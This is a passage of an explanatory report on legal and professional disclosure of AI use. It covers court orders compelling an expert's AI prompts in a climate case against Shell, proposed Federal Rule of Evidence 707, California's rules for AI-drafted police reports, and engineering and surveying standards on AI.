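Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish, who was handling pretrial disputes in the case, granted Shell's motion on 18 May 2026. The law firm Dechert believes this was the first federal decision to make an expert disclose AI prompts. Farrish entered the order as a short text on the docket, without a separate opinion. The law professor Eugene Volokh reprinted most of it in Reason's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery*.

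CLF first objected that an expert's prompts fall outside the scope of discovery. Farrish answered that a method is "fair ground for discovery" and that the way Oreskes narrowed Shell's documents to a working set was part of her method.

CLF next relied on an agreement with the other side. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 29 lets parties limit discovery by consent, and in August 2024 their lawyers had agreed by email not to seek each other's expert "notes, drafts, or communications". CLF argued that prompts were notes. Farrish would refuse otherwise relevant discovery only if such an agreement was "quite clear", and this one did not mention AI. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) advises lawyers to address AI explicitly, and Minerva26 suggests naming prompts, queries and outputs. That advice is sensible for the parties, but two sides who would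 both rather not show their experts' prompts can try to agree to hide them. The judge or jury would then have less information for evaluating either expert.

CLF's remaining objection was that it had nothing left to hand over, because Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts and Shell already had the terms. Courts normally accept a party's good-faith statement that something does not exist. Farrish did not accept CLF's, because Kaurov's own declaration had used the word "prompt", which gave Shell solid evidence for doubting it.

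The distinction between search terms and prompts makes little technical sense. A keyword index looks for a string of characters, while GPT-4o interprets any text it receives as a prompt. As Minerva26 points out, someone filtering documents with GPT-4o also has to put the keyword in an instruction, and usually revises that instruction after seeing the results. In the car park case, the engineer's search term might be "resurfacing". She could tell the model to list every document that mentions resurfacing, or only those in which resurfacing affected the deck's strength. The second instruction might well drop a contract that gives the thickness of the asphalt but never mentions strength. Both searches use the same term, so disclosing the term alone would not help the builder find the error.

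Farrish ordered CLF to revise its discovery responses to disclose any prompts or queries that Oreskes or her team had used, but he did not find that the missing prompts existed. If a diligent search turned up nothing more, CLF had to say so in a signed response, and the court could impose sanctions if that later proved untrue.

### Judge Oliver's second reason

CLF filed an objection with the district judge, Vernon Oliver, on 1 June, the day its responses were due. Two days later he suspended the order while he considered the objection. To win, CLF had to show that Farrish's ruling was clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

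CLF repeated its earlier arguments and also argued that Farrish had applied the broad relevance standard of Rule 26(b) when he should have asked only what facts or data Oreskes considered. It said the one precedent he cited on methodology, *Macchia v. ADP*, concerned fact discovery. Mayer Brown, a law firm with no stated role in the dispute, called the precedent for the order "thin".

CLF's procedural argument looked more likely to defeat Shell's request. Shell had asked for the prompts in emails and letters, but CLF said Shell had never served a formal request that a court could enforce. Kelly Twigger, Minerva26's chief executive, thought in June that the court might decide the matter on this point without ruling on the prompts.

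Oliver heard argument, accepted a further explanation from CLF of how the team had used AI, overruled every objection and affirmed the order in full. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) gives signing dates of 6 and 11 November 2026, but its timeline dates the affirmance to 20 November. The timeline also records that CLF had signed objections to Shell's requests in September 2025 without complaining that the requests came by email.

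Oliver added his own reason, holding that the prompts an expert's team uses to decide which documents she will review are part of "the basis" for her opinions under Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i). This could matter more than the point about methodology, because an opponent has to ask for material about an expert's method, whereas the basis for an opinion belongs in the report from the start. If other judges agree, an expert who filters documents with AI and leaves the prompts out of her report has served an incomplete one, and her client risks losing some or all of her evidence.

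CLF has until 18 December 2026 to comply. It told Shell in August 2025 that "no experimental prompts were stored", and by June 2026 it said that no log existed in any form. A search of Kaurov's computer may not be enough to support this. Microsoft may temporarily keep prompts and outputs to monitor abuse, so Minerva26 argues that CLF must ask Microsoft too. If nothing survives anywhere, the dispute could move on to whether CLF should have preserved the records.

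### Does the reasoning hold up?

CLF's most substantial argument is that finding documents is different from forming an opinion about them. CLF told the court that the AI only "cull[ed] a large document universe" and that Oreskes never considered the prompts when she reached her conclusions.

This is right for some opinions. If she quotes a memo in which Shell's engineers discuss storm surge, the memo shows what they knew, no matter how Kaurov found it. But if she concludes that the company rarely discussed storm surge, or that the memo was typical, her opinion is about the whole collection, so it depends on which documents the filter let through. The same is true of the car park engineer's opinion, since she blames the concrete partly because she found no sign of extra weight.

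Shell also needed the prompts less than most opponents would. The documents were its own, so it could search them for anything that contradicted Oreskes and question her at trial about what it found. The prompts would mainly help it explain why she had missed something. Reading a sample of the rejected documents would be a better way to measure what the filter missed. The builder, who has never worked with the owner's 40,000 documents, would find it much harder to guess what was missing.

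Even so, a judge deciding a discovery dispute can't easily separate the opinions that depend on the whole collection from those that don't, and many expert reports contain both. Generally allowing discovery of the filtering prompts seems more workable, provided judges still refuse demands that are out of proportion to the case.

Oliver's choice of the "basis and reasons" provision also helps here. Under the "facts or data considered" provision, CLF had a decent case, because an instruction to a computer is not obviously a fact and Oreskes cannot have considered documents that the filter kept from her. "Basis and reasons" more naturally describes a search on which an opinion depends. But the phrase is loose enough to cover library catalogue queries too, which can determine what an expert reads but which nobody expects to find in a report.

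The argument that prompts resemble notes is weaker. Rule 26 protects drafts and does not mention an expert's own notes. In *Republic of Ecuador v. Hinchee* (2013), a federal appeals court made an expert hand over his personal notes and his emails with other experts. Calling a prompt a note therefore protects it only if the parties have agreed to protect notes. Unlike an ordinary note, a filtering prompt also changes which documents the expert sees. Prompts that ask a model to write or revise the report fit the rule's protection of drafts much better.

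Mayer Brown raises the comparison with a human assistant. If Oreskes had asked a graduate student to read the documents and pull out anything on storm surge, would Shell have demanded the email in which she explained what to look for? Melissa Weberman, an Arnold & Porter lawyer quoted in *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* (Clark, 2026), makes a similar point about web searches. She says some people use AI almost like Google, "and we have never thought that Google entries would be discoverable."

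The legal difference between prompting software and emailing an assistant is smaller than it looks. Rule 26 protects the expert's communications with lawyers but not her instructions to an assistant, so Shell could have asked for that email unless the agreement covered it. The agreement might have covered it, because it protected certain communications between experts and consultants. CLF may therefore have lost a protection because its expert used software instead of a student.

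Still, one reason to treat the two differently is that a student can explain at a deposition how she read the instruction, which documents gave her trouble and what she skipped. Questioning GPT-4o a year later would not reliably establish what it did, and a later version may give different answers. The prompts and outputs are the best remaining evidence of how it selected documents. Spencer Fane's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* compares them to the formulas and code that experts routinely disclose, which seems a better analogy than the student or the Google search.

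A more practical worry is that the ruling will bring back the habits that the 2010 amendments tried to end. Experts who know that opponents will read their prompts may experiment less, or explore in a separate account and keep only a tidy final version. According to the blog Bits of Blocks, an expert in a lawsuit against 3M was cross-examined about his own ChatGPT conversation in 2026, and other experts have probably noticed. But CLF's position shows that keeping no log also causes problems. CLF has spent a year arguing about a log and still cannot show exactly how its expert's documents were chosen.

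### What the rulings leave open

Other federal judges do not have to follow a Connecticut district court's rulings. Oliver also ruled on only one use of AI, filtering documents. Neither ruling settles whether Oreskes can testify, and Shell has filed a separate motion to exclude her.

Even on filtering, it is unclear whether Farrish's order covers outputs. Shell asked for them as well as prompts, but the order's operative words cover "prompts and/or queries". An opponent usually needs both the prompts and the outputs. The prompt would show the builder what the engineer asked for, but only the output would show whether the model had found the resurfacing contract and she had overlooked it.

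The May order also did not set out what experts must record in future. Courts have begun to restrict the AI tools that parties may use on confidential documents, which complicates record-keeping. According to Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026), the court in *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case, limited parties to AI providers that delete data on request and do not train on it when working with confidential documents. An expert who uses such a provider needs to save her own copy of the log before the provider deletes it.

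The table applies Rule 26 to the car park engineer. The first row describes what the Connecticut judges decided, and the other rows are predictions.

| What the builder requests | Best argument for getting it | Best argument against | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that filtered the documents | They are part of her method and the basis of her opinion | She read the results herself | He gets them |
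| Prompts and code for the load calculation | They show how she reached the figure | She repeated the sum by hand | He probably gets them |
| Prompts asking AI to write section 4 | AI may have supplied the reasoning | They are part of a draft | She can probably withhold them, unless AI supplied facts or analysis |
| A chatbot's criticism of her draft | It shows how her opinion developed | It comments on a protected draft | Uncertain |
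| An email from her lawyer suggesting a prompt | She ran the prompt, so it became part of her method | Rule 26 protects her lawyer's communications | The email may stay protected, but the prompt she ran may not |

The chatbot's criticism is the hardest part to classify as protected or discoverable. The 2010 amendments protect drafts so that experts can revise freely, and a conversation about a draft seems to deserve the same protection. But if the chatbot raised the possibility of extra weight and the engineer ignored it, the builder has a strong reason to want that exchange. He can at least ask her about extra weight at her deposition, since opponents may question experts about alternative explanations even if the experts never considered them.

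### New York's duty to volunteer the information

Two years before Oliver's ruling, a New York judge had already found a duty to disclose in existing law. *Matter of Weber* (2024) was a family trust dispute in the Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and estates. An expert used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of the trust's losses. On the stand, he could not recall what he had asked it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, he also could not identify its sources or explain how it worked.

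The judge himself asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. The answers were roughly $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. A difference of about 0.3% would hardly matter in most valuations, but a calculator would have given the same answer three times, and nobody could tell which of these answers was correct, if any. Without the expert's prompt, the court could not establish whether he had asked Copilot the right question.

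The judge held that lawyers have an affirmative duty to disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it. The court should then hold a *Frye* hearing, whose scope is up to the judge, on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. He based this on New York's ordinary test for scientific evidence, not on a rule about AI. The duty falls on lawyers, so it works only if they ask their experts what tools they used.

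*Weber* is weak support for a general duty. It is a trial-level decision that does not bind other judges, and the expert's valuation had serious flaws unrelated to Copilot, such as not addressing fund fees or taxes. The judge could probably have rejected the valuation without making a rule on AI.

It is unclear how many New York courts have since adopted the duty. In April 2025, in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a federal court in New York declined to exclude an expert who had also used a chatbot to double-check his work. He had written his report from decades of experience before using AI, and used it only to confirm what he had written. Federal courts do not apply *Frye*, so *Ferlito* is little evidence of whether New York's state judges accept *Weber*. But the two experts had used AI for much the same purpose, which suggests that the quality of their independent work mattered more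 than their use of a chatbot.

In Florida, by contrast, anyone who signs a court filing on or after 15 June 2026 vouches that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate, but does not have to mention AI. A companion order replaced the disclosure requirements that individual Florida circuits had adopted, according to Minerva26.

### Prompts written by lawyers and parties

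Different protections apply to a lawyer's prompts. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation, and it protects a lawyer's own thinking most strongly. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California federal court applied this stronger protection to prompts that lawyers had written for their investigation, because the prompts revealed what the lawyers thought was important. Another court reached the same conclusion in *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025).

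Clients who use a chatbot on their own have less protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could see 31 documents that a criminal defendant had created with a public AI platform. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because the platform was not a lawyer and its privacy policy allowed its operator to share his data with others, including the government. The documents were not work product because the defendant had created them without his lawyer's direction. His intention to share them with his lawyer later made no difference.

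*Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan the same month, reached the opposite result. The plaintiff in an employment case was representing herself and had used generative AI to prepare it. The court protected her material as work product. That protection is normally lost only if the material reaches an adversary or is likely to, and the court regarded AI programs as "tools, not persons", so typing into one did not waive it. The plaintiff was doing the work a lawyer would otherwise have done, which helps explain the difference from *Heppner*.

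Unlike the car park engineer, none of these users was asking a court to accept their expert opinion. That difference is why the Connecticut dispute was about what Rule 26 requires experts to disclose rather than whether a privilege applied. The engineer's lawyer could ask a chatbot for weaknesses in the case and usually keep the conversation private, but the engineer would have a much weaker claim to secrecy if she used the same prompts to help form her opinion.

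The boundary is least certain when a lawyer writes a prompt and someone else runs it. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes an order in a copyright case that kept lawyers' prompts protected if no testifying witness used them. When lawyers gave prompts to investigators or client witnesses to run, however, testimony about that testing waived the protection, and the party had to hand over the prompts. The order did not concern an expert's report, but an engineer who pastes her lawyer's prompt into a document search should expect the builder to ask for it.

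## What applies when AI output is offered without an expert, or drafts a police report?

The duties described so far mostly fall on experts, so a party could try to avoid them by not calling one. Suppose the car park owner drops his engineer. His site manager uploads photographs and drawings to an AI program, which returns a one-page finding that weak concrete caused the collapse. The manager then testifies that he ran the program and got this result. He isn't an expert, so he owes the builder no declaration or report. If the builder's lawyer asks how the program allowed for extra weight on the deck, the manager can truthfully say that he doesn't know.

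American federal law has no clear rule for AI output offered without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702's reliability test applies when a testifying expert uses AI. It does not clearly apply when the output comes in through someone who merely "pressed the button", or with a written certificate and no witness at all. Such a certificate shows that the printout came from the program, not that the program was right. The rule against hearsay probably doesn't help either, because it exists to make people available for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software.

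### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, members voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The committee's example was an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice case, that concluded a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

Under the published draft, a judge could admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. This requirement applied when Rule 702 would have governed the same conclusion coming from a witness. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", presumably devices like thermometers and scales.

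After the comment period closed in February 2026, the committee rewrote the draft. The revised version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, so it excludes faxes, emails and plain copies of a phone's contents. The committee also replaced the exception for simple instruments, which many commenters had found vague, with an exemption for facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Judges already treat distances from Google Maps this way.

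The revised rule would "ordinarily" require the owner to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its finding. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The owner would also have to give the builder reasonable notice, early enough for the builder to have "a fair opportunity to meet" the evidence. The published version had addressed notice only in its explanatory note.

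The revised note lists what judges should usually consider:

- whether the inputs are adequate, including whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licences
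- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works, including the sort of information that a human expert would have to disclose

This list goes further than any of the court rules on expert declarations, because it reaches the fourth level of disclosure, tests of accuracy. But it sets out considerations for the judge, so the builder could not use it to demand a licence from the program's developer. He could argue that the developer's refusal counts against admitting the finding, which is a decent bargaining position because the owner has to prove reliability.

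The note also says that when nobody can explain a system's reasoning, the judge should normally find that the owner has not shown the method to be reliable. The owner can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by producing, for instance, validation studies that show a low error rate. This approach would probably decide most disputes about large AI models. A facial recognition system might pass, because a developer can test it on millions of faces whose identities are known. It is hard to see how the owner's program could pass, because car parks rarely collapse and don't all collapse for the same reason.

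The draft leaves a gap because the expert only has to satisfy the judge, perhaps by written statement. The owner could then present the finding to the jury without an expert testifying. The builder could call his own expert, or show that the program had produced contradictory results, but he couldn't cross-examine the program. The committee suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. It also considered requiring an expert at trial, which would have suited opponents better but would have made Rule 707 do little more than repeat Rule 702.

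### Is the rule needed?

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the published draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The Washington Legal Foundation, one opponent of the proposed rule, argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that it would let in more unreliable testimony, not less. A rule that says how to admit AI evidence without an expert may seem to encourage parties to try. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right about current law, and the revised draft's presumption in favour of an expert removes much of the worry.

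The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). This is a weak objection by itself, because Rule 707 changes little if judges would apply Rule 702 to the owner's printout anyway, and it fills a gap if some wouldn't.

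A better objection to Rule 707 is its breadth, because a rule that covers too much software would have lawyers arguing over tools that nobody seriously doubts. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Justice Department still objected after the term was changed to "artificial intelligence". It said that many technologies commonly used in court may combine AI with something else, and that it would prefer no Rule 707 at all.

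The committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet includes testimony for a January 2026 hearing against judging machines by "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and in favor of separate standards. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, thought separate standards would be unworkable. Parties often present AI output through an expert, and the judge would then have to apply two tests to one opinion.

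People also disagree about whether any of this is happening yet. The Justice Department told the committee in May that the problem had yet to materialise in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said defenders were already seeing such evidence, and gave the example of Cellebrite, software that extracts data from phones. A copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but if police feed it into an AI tool to infer who is connected to whom, the tool is doing an expert's work. Both sides have a stake in the question, since prosecutors offer this evidence and defenders have to answer it. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed judges in 2026, but it asked about deepfakes (fabricated recordings and images), so its results don't settle the disagreement.

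### Where Rule 707 stands

Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for another round of comment and put it on the agenda for a conference with technologists and trial lawyers that autumn. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on procedural rules, described the conference's purpose as evaluating whether Rule 707 and a companion draft on deepfakes are necessary.

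The committee's 15 October meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes that included speakers from OpenAI and Meta, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Opinion since then seems to be against new rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Any revival would be slow, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, or until late 2029 at the earliest.

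States often copy the federal rules of evidence, and at least one has looked at this draft. The Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence listed proposed Rule 707 as new business for its December 2025 meeting and set its next meeting for 4 December 2026 (*Agenda*, 2025). Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted its own rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

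### Police reports that AI drafts

An AI-drafted police report does have a human witness, the officer who signed it, and the defence can cross-examine him. But it may be impossible to tell which words are his. Products such as Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turn the audio from an officer's camera into a narrative for him to edit and file.

In a hypothetical case, an officer stops a man and asks to look in his bag. The man says, "You're going to anyway, aren't you?" The software writes, "He consented to the search." The officer, at the end of a long shift, leaves the sentence in. Eight months later he rereads the report to refresh his memory and sincerely testifies that the man consented.

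If the AI's draft of the police report is kept, the defence lawyer can show that the word "consented" came from the software and that the officer only approved it. She can then play the recording and ask him what he heard. If the software had instead written "He did not clearly agree" and the officer changed it to "consented", that change would be far more damaging. Without the draft, she can't tell the two cases apart, because she has only a signed report that says "consented". The officer can also blame the software for any mistake she finds, and she can't check whether he is telling the truth.

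This matters even when nobody testifies, because most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea and the police report may be the main account of events that the prosecutor reads. "Too often, police narratives become the default truth," Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a California State Senate press release.

### California and Utah

California's SB 524, signed on 10 October 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the Penal Code. Police agencies must have a policy requiring any official report written wholly or partly with AI to identify each program used and prominently include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

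The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The statute defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so an officer's edited version would not count. For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report.

Utah passed SB 180 earlier in 2025, before California's law, although Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* called California the first state to require officers to disclose AI use publicly. SB 180 requires a disclaimer on reports that AI helped to write, and the author has to certify that he checked the report for accuracy. California's law mainly adds a requirement to preserve the AI draft.

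The California law has several gaps. The California Legislature's text of an early version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft before the final one. The enacted law requires them to keep only the first, even if an officer has the software rewrite its narrative three times. The audit trail need not include the prompt, the settings or the model version. The definition of AI covers tools that write from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so it arguably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot into which an officer types his notes. The section also doesn't require the agency to give the draft to the defence, so a defendant still has to get it through ordinary criminal discovery.

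Under the statute, a draft also "shall not constitute an officer's statement". This seems fair to the officer, who never said those words. It probably prevents a defence lawyer from presenting the draft as the officer's own earlier, inconsistent account, but the section does not prevent her from asking why he changed it.

Draft One, as Axon originally sold it, did not store the AI's draft. EFF, a digital rights group that campaigned for SB 524, described the technology as "deliberately built to obscure" which parts of a finished report the AI wrote. California agencies must now keep the draft, even if the tool doesn't store it. But the duty applies only to them, and a vendor could switch on storage for them alone. A defence lawyer in another state should therefore ask early whether the draft exists, before any routine deletion.

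### Testing the machine or keeping its draft

These two approaches solve different problems. Rule 707 would make a party prove that a system is reliable, which helps most when no person in the courtroom could have reached the conclusion unaided. Preserving a facial recognition program's output would not help the defendant much, because a match score doesn't show how often such matches are wrong. For a police narrative, preserving the draft helps more than proving the system reliable. Even if 99% of Draft One's sentences were right, the defendant would need to know whether the sentence about consent was, and he needs the draft and the recording to check.

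SB 524 requires no testing, so a department can use a tool with a poor error rate as long as its officers sign what it writes. This approach relies heavily on tired officers reading carefully. Its advantage is that storing a page of text costs almost nothing, whereas validating an AI system takes money, expertise and access that a defendant rarely has.

A department also has to save the draft before anyone knows there will be a dispute. A laboratory can test a system years later if the same version still runs, but nobody can recover a deleted draft, as the missing log in the *Conservation Law Foundation* case suggests. The revised note to Rule 707 partly accounts for this by having judges ask what a system keeps and deletes.

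Rule 26's protection of draft reports would complicate extending California's approach to expert witnesses. If the car park engineer had AI write section 4 and kept its first version, she could probably withhold that version as a draft of her report. The builder could then have less access to a paid expert's AI draft than a defendant in California may have to the AI draft of a police report.

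## What must engineers and surveyors disclose about AI?

Most engineering and surveying reports are never used in court, so nobody cross-examines the author or asks for her drafts. Since March 2026, chartered surveyors have had to tell their clients in writing before they use AI for anything that matters to the job. Engineering boards in Texas, North Carolina, Alberta and British Columbia let engineers use AI without disclosing it, but hold them responsible for the result as if they had done all the work themselves. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator expects engineers to take full responsibility, disclose their use of AI, and explain in the report what role it played.

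### What a seal stands for

Officials who approve plans, banks that lend against buildings and drivers who park in them rely on engineers they will probably never meet. In the United States and Canada, they rely on the engineer's licence and seal, a stamp she puts on final documents. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors states in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) that only someone who has been in "responsible charge" of the work may seal a document.

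The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American membership body, defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who make them. An engineer who only reviews finished drawings is not in responsible charge. Many people use AI in a similar way, reviewing work it has already finished, which may not meet the NSPE's definition.

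American licensing boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes a model law for states to copy. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) include a proposal to define a seal as representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". Members were due to vote on it in August.

A reader who sees the seal therefore knows who is responsible for the work and can assume that a competent person controlled it, but does not learn how that person did it.

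### What surveyors must tell their clients

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) regulates people who value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies worldwide. Members have to comply wherever it uses the word "must". RICS will take the standard into account in disciplinary cases and thinks judges probably will too.

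The standard covers AI output that has a "material impact" on a surveying service. Pullinger and Rowlands give three examples: a summary that the surveyor relies on when writing a report, text that makes up a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to check for a fault. The last example is especially useful because it covers AI that only directs the surveyor's attention. Several court rules don't make clear whether they cover that use.

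A surveyor who decides that her use of AI is material must record the decision and her reasons. She does not have to record a decision that it is not material, so if that decision is wrong, there may be no record of it. RICS's *Responsible use of AI*, a guidance page, calls materiality a matter of professional judgement and gives the final say to RICS's Regulatory Tribunal. Using AI to book meeting rooms falls outside the standard, but using it to write emails to clients may fall within it.

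Before using AI materially, the surveyor must tell the client in writing when she will use it and for what purpose. The terms of engagement must also cover:

- which parts of the service will involve AI
- how far the firm's professional indemnity insurance covers AI, if that information is available
- how the client can contest the use of AI or seek redress
- how the client can opt out, "if at all"

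Those last three words allow a firm to offer no opt-out. A client who objects then has to hire someone else, but finds out early enough to do so.

The surveyor must then decide in writing whether each material output is reliable. She must set out her assumptions, her main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise this written decision and accept responsibility for using the output. If the output is not fit for use, the client must receive that conclusion and the reasons in writing. Firms that generate output in bulk may check random samples instead, so a client may receive an automated valuation that nobody has checked.

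Finally, the firm must be able to explain on request what type of AI system it uses, how the system works and its limits, what the firm found out before using it, how the firm manages the risks, and what it decided about reliability. RICS's *Client information note* says clients are entitled to this explanation. The list does not include the prompts, the outputs or the name of the product. Of the four levels of disclosure, the client gets the first level and the task from the second. Clients who ask may learn about accuracy tests, but the firm only has to record how far it has tested a system, even if it has not tested it at all.

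The firm also has to keep a register of its AI systems and question suppliers in writing about such things as training data. It may not learn much, and its surveyors can't tell clients about AI uses they don't know about. RICS acknowledges that vendors often call a product "AI-powered" without explaining which functions use AI.

### The engineers' ethics case

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review took up the same question in Case 24-02, which the newsletter *PR PE Matters* (2025) listed among newly available opinions in September 2025. These opinions interpret the society's code of ethics and do not bind licensing boards.

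NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* describes Engineer A, an environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence in writing. The mentor who used to review A's drafts has retired. Client W wants a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data, as well as plans to change the site's groundwater infrastructure.

Engineer A feeds the client's information into an open-source AI program that A does not know well, and after a few prompts it produces a draft report. A checks the key facts against journal articles, searches for copied phrases, changes some wording and seals the draft. For the design documents, A uses an AI drafting tool that is new to the market and unfamiliar to A, and gives the results only a cursory review. A does not mention using AI in the report or the design documents.

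The client finds the report's introduction unusually polished and says the report reads as if two people wrote it. The plans are worse, because some dimensions don't line up and they lack safety features that local regulations require.

The board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical. A was competent in the subject and checked the text thoroughly, much as A would have checked an intern's draft. But A had uploaded private information without the client's permission and had left out necessary technical citations. Using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but A acted unethically by sealing them after such a cursory review, because A had not maintained responsible charge.

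The board's finding on the report is hard to reconcile with the society's own definition of responsible charge. The program produced text from A's prompts and A then reviewed it, which looks a lot like reviewing a document after it has been prepared. The board seems to have accepted that enough checking can make up for this, at least for prose.

The confidentiality finding also rests on a technical mistake. The board treated uploading data to an "open-source" program as close to putting it in the public domain, but "open source" describes the software's licence. An engineer can run such a program on her own computer without sending the data anywhere, while a closed commercial chatbot may store everything she types. The board was right to ask about the client's permission, but it should also have asked where the data went.

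The board concluded that Engineer A had "no professional or ethical obligation to disclose AI use to Client W" unless the contract required it. Yet its discussion had said that disclosure was warranted because AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, under a provision about giving credit for engineering work. Since the conclusion is the board's formal answer, the fairest reading is that it found no general duty to disclose but regards disclosure as good practice. The board encourages engineers to "consider disclosing" AI that plays a significant role.

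Client W needed to know about the AI because the client could then have decided how closely to check the plans. Credit was a poor basis for disclosure, since software has no reputation to protect.

### What licensing bodies have added

Licensing bodies can discipline engineers, so their advice carries more weight. Much of it treats AI as another tool. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors concludes in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) that existing rules are adequate. Engineers must review AI output and are responsible for whatever they seal. The opinion does not mention telling clients about AI use. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, takes much the same view in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), which compares AI results to those from calculators and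 lookup tables.

An AI model is only partly comparable to a calculator, because it may select which calculation to do as well as perform it. With a calculator, the engineer makes that choice.

North Carolina requires engineers to be able to reproduce AI output without any AI program. They must also control the input data and keep detailed records of inputs and outputs. This demanding rule arguably excludes some of the most valuable uses of AI, such as finding patterns in sensor data that no person could find by hand.

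Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) says British Columbia has no explicit requirements to disclose AI use. Engineers must assess and document the risks, and should consider telling the client about them. Engineers who use AI for grammar may not need to document it, but if AI generates results or makes design decisions, they must document its use as fully as their own research or calculations. They must keep the records for at least ten years after the project ends. Ontario's regulator has adopted the advisory as a guideline.

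The same advisory tells engineers not to rely on AI output in work with safety or environmental risks unless they understand "the underlying processes and reasoning". Taken strictly, that would rule out large language models in most structural engineering, because nobody can fully trace how a model reaches an answer. Probably few engineers read it that way.

In 2025 NCEES adopted a position statement that calls for clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions but does not require telling the client about AI use. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shared the statement with engineers and surveyors but noted that Idaho had not made it law.

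Newfoundland and Labrador broke with this pattern in May 2026. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires engineers to tell "clients, regulators, or stakeholders" about AI that materially influences their work, though the "or" leaves it unclear whether telling the client is enough. Any report that involved AI must also refer to the tools, the sources they used and the steps the engineer took to verify the results. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers and document the results, which partly meets the fourth level of disclosure. Where nobody can inspect a tool's internal logic, PEGNL expects closer independent review, which is more realistic than British Columbia's approach. Engineers who ignore the guideline could face discipline.

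In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, argued that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, used properly and under adequate oversight, rather than whether an engineer used it. That is the better question once someone has filed a complaint, but investigators can ask it only if they know that AI was involved.

### One roof under both approaches

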